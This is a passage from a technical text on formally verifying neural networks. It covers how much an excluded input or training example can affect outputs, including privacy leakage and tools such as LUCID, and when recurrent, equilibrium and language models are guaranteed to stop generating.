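Let *x* range from 0 to 1 and *s* from −1 to 1, and let the decision be yes when *y* exceeds 0.5. Changing *s* moves the output by at most 0.01, and it can change the decision only when *x* is above 0.49 and at most 0.5. At *x* = 0.495, the answer is no when *s* = 0 and yes when *s* = 1. A verifier that checks exact independence might return *x* = 0.2 with *s* = 0 and *s* = 1, where the outputs are 0.2 and 0.21. This disproves independence but doesn't show whether the effect is larger for other inputs.

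Wurm judged that the effect is usually small but did not measure it. In Zhang and Sun's fairness tests, changing the protected attribute altered up to 74 per cent of an ordinary network's decisions. So the effect has to be measured, and there are several ways to do it. Urban (2025), in *Static Analyses for the Properties, Programs, and People of Tomorrow*, similarly argues that yes-or-no properties of programs in general are often too strong in practice, and that asking how far a program is from satisfying them is more useful.

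### Bounding the slope

One way is to bound the derivative of the output with respect to *s*, which is the slope of the output when only *s* changes. If the slope is never steeper than *L* in either direction, then

|N(u, s) − N(u, s′)| ≤ L · |s − s′|.

If *s* varies over a range of width *w*, the network has tolerance independence with ε = *Lw*. With several excluded inputs, we can change them one at a time and add the bounds.

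A ReLU has slope 0 for negative inputs and slope 1 for positive ones, but its slope at zero is undefined. Software usually uses 0 there, which can be misleading. For example, ReLU(*s*) − ReLU(−*s*) equals *s*, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but the software computes a slope of 0 at *s* = 0. A proof can avoid this problem because, when *u* is fixed and *s* varies, the output of a ReLU network is continuous and consists of finitely many straight pieces, so we can apply the inequality to each piece and add up the results. If a verifier hasn't determined whether a ReLU's input is positive or negative, it can allow any slope from 0 to 1.

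In the network with the weight of −0.99, the slope of the output is

g₁ + g₂ − 0.99g₃ − g₄,

where g₁ to g₄ are the slopes of the four ReLUs. If each can be anything from 0 to 1, the total lies between −1.99 and 2, and the output could move by as much as 4. Splitting into cases gives a much better bound. The slope is 0.01 when *s* is positive and 0 when *s* is negative, whatever the sign of *x* + *s*. With *L* = 0.01 and a range of width 2, the output moves by at most 0.02. This is still twice the true figure, because the slope is 0 over half the range. Bounding the two halves separately and adding gives exactly 0.01.

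This takes three cases, compared with nine for the product network. The slope at a point depends on only one run, so a verifier can bound it without considering every combination of active units in two runs.

If the slope is zero throughout a connected range of *s*, the output is constant there for each *u*, which proves exact independence. The range must be connected. For example, the earlier network y = x + ReLU(s − 1) − ReLU(s − 2) has slope zero for *s* between 0 and 1 and again between 2 and 3, but its output is 1 higher in the second range. For an attribute recorded as 0 or 1, the bound must likewise cover all the values in between, even though no applicant has them. The function must also be continuous, because a unit that jumps from 0 to 1 has slope zero on both sides of the jump.

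Even an exact bound on the slope can give a very loose bound on the change in output. The narrow spike described earlier is 1 high and one hundred-millionth wide on each side, so its slope is 100 million. The inequality therefore allows the output to change by as much as 100 million when *s* goes from 0 to 1, far more than the spike's height.

Singh (2025) describes how verifiers can prove properties of gradients, which are collections of such slopes, by computing sets guaranteed to contain every possible value. The software package *NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2022) instead performs ordinary sensitivity analysis, using the slopes of a network's output with respect to its inputs to estimate how important each input is. Slopes calculated only at the points in a dataset help describe a network, but they do not bound its behaviour between those points and would almost certainly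 miss the spike.

### Finding the largest change

A verifier can also use the product network to find the largest possible difference between *N*(*u*, *v*) and *N*(*u*, *v*′), which is the smallest valid ε. This method works even when the excluded input takes only a few discrete values, and steep but narrow spikes do not affect it.

The problem is co-NP-complete, like exact independence, but an unfinished search can still give a bound, while an unfinished search for exact independence may prove nothing. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Guarding the Privacy of Label-Only Access to Neural Network Classifiers*, point out that mixed-integer optimisers can stop at any time and return a range that contains the true maximum. An optimiser that stops with a range of 0.008 to 0.013 has proved tolerance independence with ε = 0.013.

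The tightness of the bound depends on how long the optimiser runs, and given enough time the bound is exact, apart from rounding. The method can handle roughly the same networks for which verifiers can prove other properties that compare two runs of a network, since the construction is the same.

### How often can the decision change?

A lender may care less about the largest change in a score than about how many decisions change. In the example, the decision depends on *s* in 1 per cent of the range of *x*. FairQuant's percentages, described earlier, are proved lower bounds on the share of inputs for which an attribute never changes the decision and the share for which it always does.

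Urban and Airbus used the method behind Libra to study a network that warns pilots when a landing may overrun the runway. The network has 12 ReLUs and six inputs: weight, temperature, altitude, speed, wind and runway slope. Its output is an instruction to land or to go around. The excluded input was altitude, within a certain range.

The share of the input space that the tool could analyse depended mainly on how tight its bounds were. Urban reports that it covered 47 per cent using simple ranges and pieces no narrower than half of each input's range. Allowing pieces half as wide raised this to between 77 and 84 per cent, in 9 to 65 seconds. By combining several kinds of bounds, the tool covered the whole space in about two seconds. The tighter bounds probably saved time because the tool had to cut fewer pieces.

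Larger networks were much harder to analyse, unless the region was small:

| ReLUs | Whole input space: share analysed | Whole input space: time | 1% of input space: time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 61% | 10 h 25 min | 4 min |
| 320 | 24% | 9 h 42 min | 21 min |
| 1,280 | 0% | over 13 h | 3 h 32 min |

In the last column, the tool analysed the whole of the smaller region. These figures measure how much of the space the tool could analyse, not how often the excluded input made no difference.

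When a network has finitely many possible inputs, another approach is to count those that have a given property. *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (2020) argues for counting because a few counterexamples seem acceptable in a neural network, unlike in a conventional program. It describes NPAQ, a tool for binarised networks, whose weights and activations have only two possible values. NPAQ translates the network and the property into a logical formula, and the number of solutions to the formula gives the number of inputs with the property. Its uses include measuring fairness. For decision independence, the formula would describe two runs that agree on the allowed inputs but lead to different decisions.

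An ordinary verifier only needs the formula to be satisfiable exactly when a counterexample exists. For counting, the translation must also ensure that each input with the property counts exactly once, even though the formula contains many auxiliary variables for the network's internal values. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (Saxena, 2019) describes an encoding that ensures this.

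Exact counting is usually too slow, so NPAQ estimates the count. It guarantees, with at least a chosen probability, that the estimate is within a chosen factor of the true count. This is weaker than a proof, but stronger than simple sampling when the counted inputs are rare, because random samples can miss them all, as with the spike. *Quantitative Symbolic Robustness Verification for Quantized Neural Networks*, by Downing, Eiers and colleagues, also counts inputs near a given one to measure robustness, for networks that store numbers with limited precision.

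### Small effects can reveal a secret

If the excluded input is a secret, bounding the size of its effect or the share of decisions it changes is not enough to protect it. Suppose an observer knows that *x* = 0.3 and sees the full output *y* of the network with the weight of −0.99. If *y* = 0.3072, the observer can work out that *s* = 0.72, because *s* = 100(*y* − *x*) whenever *s* is positive. Although *s* changes the output by at most 0.01, the observer can recover every positive value of *s* exactly.

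The standard measure of leakage is the number of bits the output reveals. Phan describes a 2009 result that the maximum leakage of a deterministic program is the logarithm of the number of its possible outputs. To apply it here, we fix the allowed inputs and count the outputs that different values of the excluded input can produce. If there is only one, the leakage is log₂ 1 = 0 bits, which means exact independence.

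A network that outputs only yes or no therefore leaks at most one bit per answer. Rounding also limits leakage. If the lender rounds *y* to two decimal places, then for *x* = 0.3 the output is either 0.30 or 0.31, so the leakage is again at most one bit, whatever the distribution of *s*. If *s* is spread evenly from −1 to 1, the output is 0.31 a quarter of the time, and the average leakage is about 0.81 bits.

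Two copies of a network are enough to test for exact independence, but not to bound leakage. Showing that more than *n* outputs are possible takes *n* + 1 runs with different outputs, so disproving a limit of four takes five runs. Phan cites a proof that no fixed number of runs is enough to bound leakage in general. An early method for ordinary programs joined *n* + 1 copies and became very slow as the number of outputs grew. Phan instead counted solutions to logical formulas, which cut the time for some programs from the Linux kernel from hours to seconds.

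### Counting outcomes and measuring their range

Mazzucato, Campion and Urban (2024), in *Quantitative Input Usage Static Analysis*, developed a method that can measure either the number of outputs or the distance between them. Their two measures vary one input while holding the others fixed, and take the worst case over the values of the other inputs:

- **Outcomes** is the largest number of different outputs that the input can produce.
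- **Range** is the largest difference between the highest and lowest of those outputs.

Range is the smallest ε for which tolerance independence holds, and the logarithm of Outcomes is the maximum leakage about that input, in bits. Exact independence means that Outcomes is 1 and Range is 0.

The two can disagree about which input matters more. Mazzucato and colleagues give the example of a program that rates the risk of an aircraft landing from 0 to 3, using the angle of approach and the speed:

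| | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle −4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Angle 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Changing the angle can produce only two different ratings at any given speed, but they can be 3 apart. Changing the speed can produce three ratings, but they are at most 2 apart. So speed has the higher Outcomes, and angle has the higher Range.

To compute these measures without trying every combination of input values, the method divides possible outputs into intervals, called buckets. Like Libra, it then works backwards from each bucket to a set containing every combination that leads there, drops the input of interest from the combinations and looks for overlaps between the sets. The largest number of sets that all overlap is an upper bound on Outcomes, and the combined width of their buckets gives a bound on Range.

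The width of the buckets limits the precision of the bound. For the network with the weight of −0.99, buckets 0.01 wide give a bound on Range of 0.02, because the output can move between two neighbouring buckets. Buckets 0.001 wide reduce the bound to 0.011, but there are ten times as many to analyse.

The backward analysis can also be too loose. When the angle in the landing program could be anything from −4 to 4, the method gave both inputs the same score on both measures. The program uses the absolute value of the angle, and a single convex shape cannot include angles on both sides of zero without including those in between. Splitting the range at zero made the scores differ again. The split is safe for measuring the effect of speed, but measuring the effect of the angle also requires comparing angles from the two halves.

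Mazzucato and colleagues tested the method only on small programs. One reconstructed part of the analysis in a 2010 economics article on public debt, in which a single observation from Norway had an unusually large influence on an average. According to the method, changing this observation could move the average by up to 10 percentage points, while changing any other could move it by at most 5. However, some of the published bounds appear to be wrong. Each British observation makes up a sixteenth of the average and can vary by 40 points, so it can move the average by 2.5, but the stated upper bound is 2.

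Neural networks appear in the paper only as future work. However, the same group proved in *Quantitative Static Timing Analysis* that certain numerical inputs don't affect the number of loop iterations in a real cryptographic library, so an attacker cannot learn about those inputs from the iteration count.

### When the excluded input is a training example

A person's data can also influence a network's output without being one of its inputs, if the network was trained on that data. If a hospital trains a network on patients' records, someone who can query the network may be able to work out whether a particular patient's record was used. Some of these attacks work even if the network returns only the predicted class.

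We can state this as an independence property by treating training as part of the computation. If the network's structure and all random choices are fixed, the dataset determines the trained network, so the predicted label is a function of the dataset and the query. The label is independent of a training example if removing that example cannot change the label.

The usual protection is differential privacy, which adds randomness so that one example has little effect. A randomised procedure *A* is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one example and any set *O* of outputs,

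Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ O].

Here ε limits the ratio of two probabilities, not a change in the output. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and when ε is 0 the two probabilities must be equal. The guarantee covers every possible dataset, so training usually has to add a lot of noise, which makes the network less accurate. Individual differential privacy requires the same protection only for the examples in one given dataset.

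Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen noticed that many queries meet this weaker requirement without any noise, because the predicted label is the same whichever single example is left out. Their system, LUCID, identifies such queries by the network's confidence, which they define as the highest score's lead over the next highest. For each class, it computes a bound on the confidence the network can have in that class when removing some training example would change the label. It then handles each query as follows:

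- If the confidence is above the bound for the predicted class, LUCID returns the label unchanged.
- Otherwise, it picks a label at random, giving the predicted label a weight of e^(ε/2) and every other label a weight of 1.

With two classes, the second rule returns the predicted label about 62 per cent of the time when ε = 1 and 50 per cent of the time when ε = 0.

Suppose the full dataset produces the network y = x + 0.01 · ReLU(s), removing one particular record produces y = x, and removing any other record changes nothing. The threshold is again 0.5. The full network outputs yes and the other outputs no only if *x* is at most 0.5 and *y* is above 0.5. In that case *y* exceeds the threshold by at most 0.01, which happens at *x* = 0.5 and *s* = 1. So LUCID returns a yes unchanged if *y* is above 0.51. It never has to randomise a no, because the other network also outputs no whenever the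 full network does.

The bound is sound but imprecise. For *x* = 0.505 and *s* = 0, both networks output yes, but *y* is only 0.505, so LUCID randomises the answer unnecessarily. Using a separate bound for each class reduces this unnecessary randomisation. In Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen's example with 7,000 training points, the bounds for the two classes were 6.6 and 15. Using 15 for both would have added unnecessary noise to many predictions of the first class.

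Computing the bounds is difficult because they must cover every possible query and thousands of networks, one for each example left out. LUCID groups similar networks into a hyper-network, which represents the whole group. A mixed-integer program finds the highest confidence at which the original network and some member of the group might disagree. If the result is too loose, LUCID splits the group into smaller groups of more similar networks. It discards a group when the bound for another group already covers it. It also tracks the differences between matching neurons, as differential verifiers do, and replaces some neurons with linear bounds where the differences are small.

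Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen tested LUCID on four datasets: Adult Census, credit card defaults, Twitter spam accounts, and cryptojacking, the unauthorised use of computers to mine cryptocurrency. LUCID reduced accuracy by an average of 1.4 per cent with ε = 0 and 1.2 per cent with weaker privacy. Two methods for differentially private training reduced accuracy by an average of 12.7 per cent, and they cannot provide ε = 0.

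The comparison favours LUCID partly because its guarantee is narrower. LUCID protects one dataset, and only while users see only labels, whereas differentially private training protects any dataset, and one of the two methods also protects people if the weights become public. The definition also compares *D* and *D*′ with the noise in the same places, although LUCID uses the training data to choose those places. Someone who repeats queries might discover where the answers are random, and the definition does not limit what this reveals.

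The method also requires retraining the network once for every example in the dataset. This is feasible for small networks and several thousand records, but would take far too much compute for a large language model. For queries above the bound, however, the method proves that the decision would be the same if any single training example had been left out, and the proof covers the whole input space rather than a sample of queries.

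## Can it be proved that a computation stops whatever some of its parts hold?

A feedforward network always finishes because its layers are fixed, so one pass takes the same number of additions and multiplications whatever the inputs and hidden units hold. The running example always evaluates four ReLUs and one sum.

Other networks repeat a computation until some condition holds. A recurrent network repeatedly applies the same layers to its own previous state, and an equilibrium model does so until the state settles. Early-exit and adaptive-depth networks skip the remaining layers once an intermediate result is good enough. A language model generates text one token at a time until it produces an end token. In all of these networks, the data can affect how long the computation takes, and in some, whether it ever ends.

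### A counter that may or may not reach zero

Suppose each step of a loop replaces the value of a unit *c* with ReLU(c − 1), and the loop ends when *c* = 0. If *c* starts at 3.5, it becomes 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and then 0, so the loop stops after 4 steps. If another unit *h* has no effect on *c*, the loop stops after 4 steps whatever *h* holds.

Now suppose that each step replaces *c* with ReLU(c − 1 + h), where *h* stays constant:

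| h | Successive values of c | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5, 0 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 3.4, 3.3, 3.2, … , 0 | 35 |
| 1 | 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, … | never stops |

Let *T*(*u*, *v*) be the number of steps the loop takes when its allowed part holds *u* and its excluded part holds *v*, with *T* = ∞ if it never stops. The excluded part can be an input or, as here, the value of a hidden unit. We can then ask for three different properties, for all *u*, *v* and *v*′:

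- **Termination:** *T*(*u*, *v*) is finite.
- **Termination independence:** *T*(*u*, *v*) is finite exactly when *T*(*u*, *v*′) is.
- **Stopping-time independence:** *T*(*u*, *v*) = *T*(*u*, *v*′).

Which of them the counter has, starting from 3.5, depends on the range of *h*:

| Range of h | Termination | Termination independence | Stopping-time independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | yes | yes | yes, always 4 steps |
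| 0 to 0.5 | yes | yes | no, 4 to 7 steps |
| 0 to 1 | no | no | no |
| 1 to 2 | no | yes | yes, it never stops |

The usual way to prove termination is to find a quantity that cannot fall below zero but falls by at least a fixed amount at every step. When *h* is at most 0.5, *c* is such a quantity, because it falls by at least 0.5 per step until it reaches zero, so a loop starting from 3.5 takes at most 7 steps. If *h* can be any number from 0 up to but not including 1, the loop still stops, but no single limit on the number of steps holds for every *h*. With *h* = 0.999999, it takes 3.5 million steps.

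### Tracing what feeds the stopping test

If no value used in the stopping test depends on the excluded part, the stopping time does not depend on it either, as in the version of the counter that ignores *h*.

Dependency analysis can check this condition, but it has to follow influences across steps. For example, *h* might feed a unit *k* that feeds *c* one step later. The analysis starts with the units in the stopping test, adds every unit that feeds them, and repeats until it finds no new ones. If this set does not include the excluded part, the test gives the same result at every step of both runs, so either both stop at the same step or neither stops.

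The rule proves that the stopping time does not depend on *h*, but not that the computation stops. For one known starting value, a single run can show that it stops. The first counter, run from 3.5, stops after 4 steps, so by the rule it does so for every value of *h*. For a range of starting values, we need the argument about a falling quantity, which shows that the counter takes at most 10 steps from any start between 0 and 10.

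As with outputs, this analysis can raise false alarms. For example, when *h* is between 0 and 0.1, it feeds into the second counter's stopping test, but the loop always takes 4 steps.

A similar rule in computer security forbids any loop whose stopping condition depends on a secret. In *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*, Askarov, Hunt and colleagues call this rule draconian and say that many popular tools enforce a weaker requirement because it accepts more programs.

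### What a loop can reveal by not stopping

The weaker requirement, termination-insensitive non-interference, in its simplest form requires two runs with the same allowed inputs to give the same output if both stop. A program that loops forever when the secret is 0, and otherwise outputs 0, meets this requirement. Someone who notices that the program has not stopped can still infer that the secret is 0. Such a program leaks at most one bit per run.

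The leak can be much larger if the program publishes results as it runs. Askarov and colleagues give the example of a program that publishes 0, 1, 2 and so on, and enters an endless loop when it reaches the secret number, so the last number it publishes is the secret. Several real tools would accept this program because its runs publish the same numbers in the same order and differ only in how many they publish. A language model that shows its text token by token also publishes results as it runs, so a proof about its finished answers would not rule out this kind of leak.

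But such a leak is slow. Askarov and colleagues proved that a program with the termination-insensitive property cannot reliably reveal a secret in time polynomial in the secret's length. The counting program may have to publish about 2⁶⁴ numbers to reveal a 64-bit secret.

Termination-sensitive non-interference closes this gap. *Constraint-based Relational Verification* (Unno, Terauchi and Koskinen, 2021) defines it as termination-insensitive non-interference plus co-termination of two copies of the program, which means that one copy stops exactly when the other does. If the two copies share their allowed inputs, co-termination is the same as termination independence.

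Unno and colleagues point out that no finite record of the runs can refute co-termination. Suppose one copy of the counter has stopped and another is still running after a million steps. The second copy may have *h* = 1 and never stop, or *h* = 0.999999 and stop after 2.5 million more steps. To refute termination independence, we need to prove that one run never stops, for example by observing that *h* = 1 leaves *c* at 3.5. Stopping-time independence is easier to refute. If one run has stopped after *k* steps and the other has not, the two finite records are a counterexample, so this is a two-run property.

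Unno and colleagues built a tool called PCSAT to prove co-termination. One of their examples has two loops that run while *x* is positive. The first subtracts *y* from *x* at each step, and the second subtracts 2*y*. PCSAT proves that the loops co-terminate if both start with the same whole numbers *x* and *y*. It advances them together while both are running, and shows that if one has stopped and the other has not, *y* must be at least 1. The remaining loop's *x* therefore falls at every step, so that loop must stop too. PCSAT solved 15 of 20 problems of this and related kinds automatically, and the other five after a person supplied part of the argument. All 20 were short ordinary programs, not neural networks.

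### Time as an output

An observer with a clock can learn when a computation stops, as well as whether it does. *Timing- and Termination-Sensitive Secure Information Flow* (Kashyap, Wiedermann and Hardekopf, 2011) treats termination as a special case of timing, since it is the difference between "sometime" and "never". The paper distinguishes a weak model of time, which counts a program's steps, from a strong one, which measures real time. Suppose a program copies one variable if a secret is true and another if it is false. Both branches take one step, but one may be faster because its variable is already in the processor's cache. Stopping-time independence belongs to the weak model, so it does not guarantee equal times on a clock.

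Within the weak model, we can treat the number of steps as another output by adding a unit that starts at 0 and increases by 1 at each step until the loop stops. For a loop that always stops, stopping-time independence is then the same as exact independence for this unit's final value.

Early-exit networks show why this output needs its own proof. *Why should we add early exits to neural networks?* (Scardapane, Scarpiniti and colleagues, 2020) describes them as networks that can predict partway through their stack of layers, which can greatly reduce the time per prediction. *NACHOS* (2024) writes such a network as a sequence of blocks, where a small classifier after block *i* turns that block's result into a prediction. A common rule is to stop at the first classifier whose confidence exceeds a threshold. The network always stops by the last block, but where it stops may depend on an excluded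 input.

Suppose the first classifier computes the score

y = x + 0.01 · ReLU(s)

from the previous section, and the network stops there if *y* exceeds 0.8. At *x* = 0.795 it stops after one block when *s* = 1, because the score is 0.805, but goes on to the second block when *s* = 0. Even if the final decision is yes in both cases, someone who times the network can tell the two values of *s* apart. Since the number of blocks is fixed, a verifier can look for such pairs with an ordinary product network that outputs the classifiers' scores as well as the final decision.

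Adaptive computation time, which Alex Graves introduced in 2016 for recurrent networks, has no built-in last block. At each step the network computes a halting value between 0 and 1, and it stops when the total of these values gets close to 1. The total may never get there; for example, if the halting values are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, it stays below 1/2. A positive lower limit on the halting values rules this out. If each value is the sigmoid of a score, and a verifier has proved that the score is never below −3, every halting value is at least 0.047 and the network stops within 22 steps. That limit applies whatever the excluded part holds, but the exact number of steps may still depend on that part.

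### Loops that can simulate any program

No method can settle such questions for every network. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that the halting problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. In the 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed that a recurrent network with fixed weights can simulate any Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) recounts that a network with 886 hidden units can do this, simulating one step of the machine at each of its own steps.

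Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) show in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that very narrow networks are enough. They study loops that repeatedly apply one ReLU network to four numbers between 0 and 1. The network may have many layers, but no layer has more than four units.

To fit a machine's memory into so few numbers, the construction writes a sequence of bits as a fraction in base 4, with the digit 1 for a 0 and the digit 3 for a 1. The bits 0, 1, 1 become 1/4 + 3/16 + 3/64 = 0.484375. If the first bit is 0, the fraction lies between 0.25 and 0.5, and if it is 1, between 0.75 and 1. The gap between the two ranges lets ReLUs read the first bit:

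bit = 4·ReLU(z − 0.5) − 4·ReLU(z − 0.75).

The network can then remove that bit by computing 4*z* − 1 − 2·bit. In the example this gives 0.9375, or 3/4 + 3/16, which encodes the remaining bits 1, 1. Ordinary binary fractions would not work, because 0.0111… and 0.1 are the same number, and because reading the first bit would require a sudden jump, which a ReLU network cannot produce.

Two of the four numbers store the memory to the left and right of the machine's current position, and one of these also holds the machine's internal state. The third holds intermediate results. The fourth becomes positive if the simulation ever reads an invalid digit, and it never returns to zero afterwards, so the question put to a verifier can exclude such runs. This is needed because the starting region in verification is normally a box, and most points in a box do not represent any sequence of bits.

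Bournez and colleagues then ask whether a loop that starts somewhere in one region can ever reach another, for example the region where it stops. The difficulty depends on the limit on the number of steps:

| Limit on the number of steps | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| written in unary, as one stroke per step | NP-complete |
| written in binary | NEXP-complete |
| none | undecidable |

A limit of a million steps takes a million strokes to write in unary but only 20 digits in binary, so a short question can describe a very long run. NEXP is like NP but allows exponential instead of polynomial time. NEXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, whatever the answer to P versus NP. With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable even for a single starting point.

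Termination independence is also undecidable. Take a network that simulates any given program, and let *f* be a unit that is 0 until the program halts and 1 afterwards. Add an excluded unit *s*, fixed at either 0 or 1, and end the loop when *f* + *s* is at least 1. The loop stops at once if *s* = 1, but if *s* = 0 it stops only if the program halts. Whether the loop stops is therefore independent of *s* exactly when the program halts, so an algorithm that decided termination independence would solve the halting problem.

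This loop's stopping time always depends on *s*, because the loop takes no steps when *s* = 1 and at least one when *s* = 0, so we can't use it to draw conclusions about stopping-time independence. We can instead end the loop when *f* + *s* is at least 2. It then never stops when *s* = 0, and stops when *s* = 1 only if the program halts, so the stopping time is independent of *s* exactly when the program never halts.

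Proving an output's exact independence runs into the same obstacle. Chen and colleagues showed that no algorithm can decide whether two recurrent networks compute the same function, or even whether a given recurrent network could do without all its hidden units.

These results do not prevent proofs about particular loops, such as the counter. They also assume exact arithmetic. Each simulated bit takes two binary digits, so a standard 32-bit floating-point number, with 24 significant binary digits, can hold about 12 simulated bits. A loop with finitely many possible states must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat forever, so its termination is decidable in principle, but four 32-bit numbers have 2¹²⁸ possible combinations.

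### Setting a limit on the number of steps

A loop capped at *K* steps always stops, and a verifier can unroll it into a feedforward network with *K* copies of the repeated layers in a row. Stopping-time independence up to step *K* is then an ordinary property of a product network.

Unrolling can also prove that a loop without a cap terminates, if a verifier shows that the loop has stopped by step *K* for every permitted input. For the counter with *h* between 0 and 0.5, simple ranges are enough to show this, because the upper limit on *c* starts at 3.5 and falls by 0.5 in each copy, reaching zero in the seventh. If the loop is still running for some inputs at step *K*, the verifier can try a larger *K*, but it may never succeed. When *h* can be any number from 0 up to but not including 1, no *K* is large enough for every input, although the loop always stops.

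Unrolling a long loop takes a lot of computation. Bournez and colleagues conclude that the computation needed for verification depends on the number of steps rather than on the width of the network. They think restricting how a loop behaves is more promising. Their simulation multiplies small differences by 4 whenever it reads a bit, so a loop that never enlarges differences could not work this way. They believe, but have not proved, that such loops are easier to verify.

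### Equilibrium models that are certain to settle

A deep equilibrium model replaces a stack of layers with one map *f* that the computer applies to its own output. For an input *u*, the result is an equilibrium, a state *z* with *f*(*z*, *u*) = *z*. In practice a solver stops when the state changes by less than some tolerance. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (2026) points out that the solver is not guaranteed to converge for ordinary models of this kind, so the amount of computation they need is unpredictable.

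The simplest guarantee requires *f* to be a contraction, which means that for some fixed κ below 1, applying *f* to any two states leaves them at most κ times as far apart as before. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, *f* then has exactly one equilibrium, and applying *f* repeatedly leads to it from any starting state. *Certified Inference and Training for Deep Equilibrium Networks* (2026) gives a condition that is easy to check. A layer is a contraction if its activation function never increases distances, which is true of ReLU, and its weight matrix never multiplies a vector's length by more than κ. This condition does not depend on the input, so checking the weights once proves that the loop settles whatever the excluded inputs hold.

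A simple model has a single unit *z* that starts at 0 and repeatedly becomes ReLU(0.5*z* + *s*), where *s* is between 0 and 1. The update is a contraction with κ = 0.5, and its equilibrium is 2*s*. The first change is *s*, and each later change is half the one before. If the solver stops at the first change of 0.001 or less, it takes 11 steps when *s* = 1, 8 steps when *s* = 0.1 and 1 step when *s* = 0. The loop therefore has termination but not stopping-time independence. This is typical, since the number of iterations depends on the contraction rate and on how difficult the input is, according to *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026). An engineer who wants to hide *s* can always run 11 steps, although some of them are wasted on easy inputs.

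The number of steps needed can be computed in advance. *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (2025) gives a rate for solvers that move the state only a fraction β of the way to its new value. Each step multiplies the upper bound on the distance to the equilibrium by |1 − β| + βκ. If κ = 0.5, each step halves the bound when β = 1 and reduces it to 60 per cent of its previous value when β = 0.8.

A contraction also makes the result nearly independent of the loop's starting state, which can matter if that state is left over from an earlier computation. *Certified Inference and Training for Deep Equilibrium Networks* proves that if one more application of *f* would move a state by *r*, the state is within *r*/(1 − κ) of the equilibrium. With *r* = 0.001 and κ = 0.5, this distance is at most 0.002, so two runs with the same inputs but different starting states end within 0.004 of each other. This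 is tolerance independence from the starting state, and the exact equilibrium does not depend on it at all.

Being a contraction is a strong restriction. *Monotone operator equilibrium networks* (2020) uses a weaker condition and writes the weights in a form that always satisfies it, so training cannot violate it. For a single unit, the condition is that its weight on itself is less than 1. Whether a loop stops can depend on the solver as well as on the network. For example, a unit that repeatedly replaces its state *z* with ReLU(−3*z* + 4), starting from 0, alternates between 4 and 0 forever, although *z* = 1 is an equilibrium. A solver that adds three quarters of *z* to one quarter of −3*z* + 4, then applies the ReLU, goes from 0 to 1 in one step and stays there. *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (2026) explains that under a slightly stronger form of the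 condition, solvers of this type reduce the error by at least a constant factor per step.

### When does generated text end?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, including the end token, and a decoding method picks one. This choice is usually random, so the natural definition of termination is that the text ends with probability one.

*A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) shows that a language model's text ends with probability one exactly when some *p*(*t*) equals 1 or the sum *p*(1) + *p*(2) + … is infinite. Here *p*(*t*) is the probability that the text ends at step *t*, given that it has not ended earlier.

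A model can generate text forever even if the end token has a nonzero probability at every step. In one of Du and colleagues' examples, a recurrent network has a single ReLU that counts up by 1 at each step, and the probability of ending falls from 0.5 to 0.27, 0.12, 0.05 and so on. These probabilities shrink so quickly that their sum is finite, and the text has only about a 0.702 probability of ever ending. If *p*(*t*), the probability of ending at step *t* once the text has reached it, is 1/(*t* + 1) instead, the sum is infinite. The probability of still running after *n* steps is then 1/(*n* + 1), which approaches zero, so the text ends with probability 1. But it approaches zero so slowly that the average length is infinite.

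For transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, Du and colleagues proved that the generated text ends with probability one if the number of layers is fixed. There are only finitely many tokens, so the numbers that represent them are bounded. Attention, the operation that combines information from different tokens, computes weighted averages, which cannot exceed the largest of their inputs however long the text is. All scores therefore stay within fixed limits, and the probability of the end token never falls below some positive number ε. The chance that the text has not ended after *n* tokens is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this is less than 1 in 20,000 after 10,000 tokens. Because ε depends on the weights but not on the prompt, the result holds whatever the prompt contains.

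The theorem assumes that the decoding method samples from all the tokens. Most methods ignore the unlikely ones, and Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, proved that this can prevent the text from ever ending. Suppose that at every step a model gives token A a probability of 0.5, token B 0.4 and the end token 0.1:

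| Decoding method | Tokens it considers | Does the text end? |
|---|---|---|
| sampling from all tokens | A, B, end | with probability one, after 10 steps on average |
| greedy (always the likeliest token) | A | never |
| top-*k* with *k* = 2 | A, B | never |
| nucleus (the likeliest tokens, until their total exceeds 0.8) | A, B | never |

Welleck and colleagues also found this problem in trained recurrent models, where some texts grew far longer than any in the training data. One of their two remedies, for top-*k* and nucleus sampling, is to always keep the end token among the candidates. Its probability is then at least as high as in the original model, so the earlier argument applies.

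Guaranteeing that greedy decoding stops requires a change to the model. In Welleck and colleagues' self-terminating model, the probability of not ending is multiplied at each step by a factor of at most 1 − ε, so the end token becomes steadily more likely. With ε = 0.01, its probability exceeds one half by the 69th step, because 0.99⁶⁹ is just under 0.5, and greedy decoding must then choose it. This proves that decoding stops for any prompt and any hidden state, and the proof depends only on the form of the last layer. However, the model can never write a longer text greedily unless its designer picks a smaller ε.

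Without such a design, the question can be undecidable. Chen and colleagues built a recurrent ReLU network that simulates a given program while it generates text. If the program never halts, the end token's probability shrinks so fast that the text ends less than 15 per cent of the time. If the program halts, that probability starts to rise and the text ends with probability one. They also constructed a two-layer network that gradient descent leaves unchanged although its text may never end, which shows that training does not necessarily prevent endless text.

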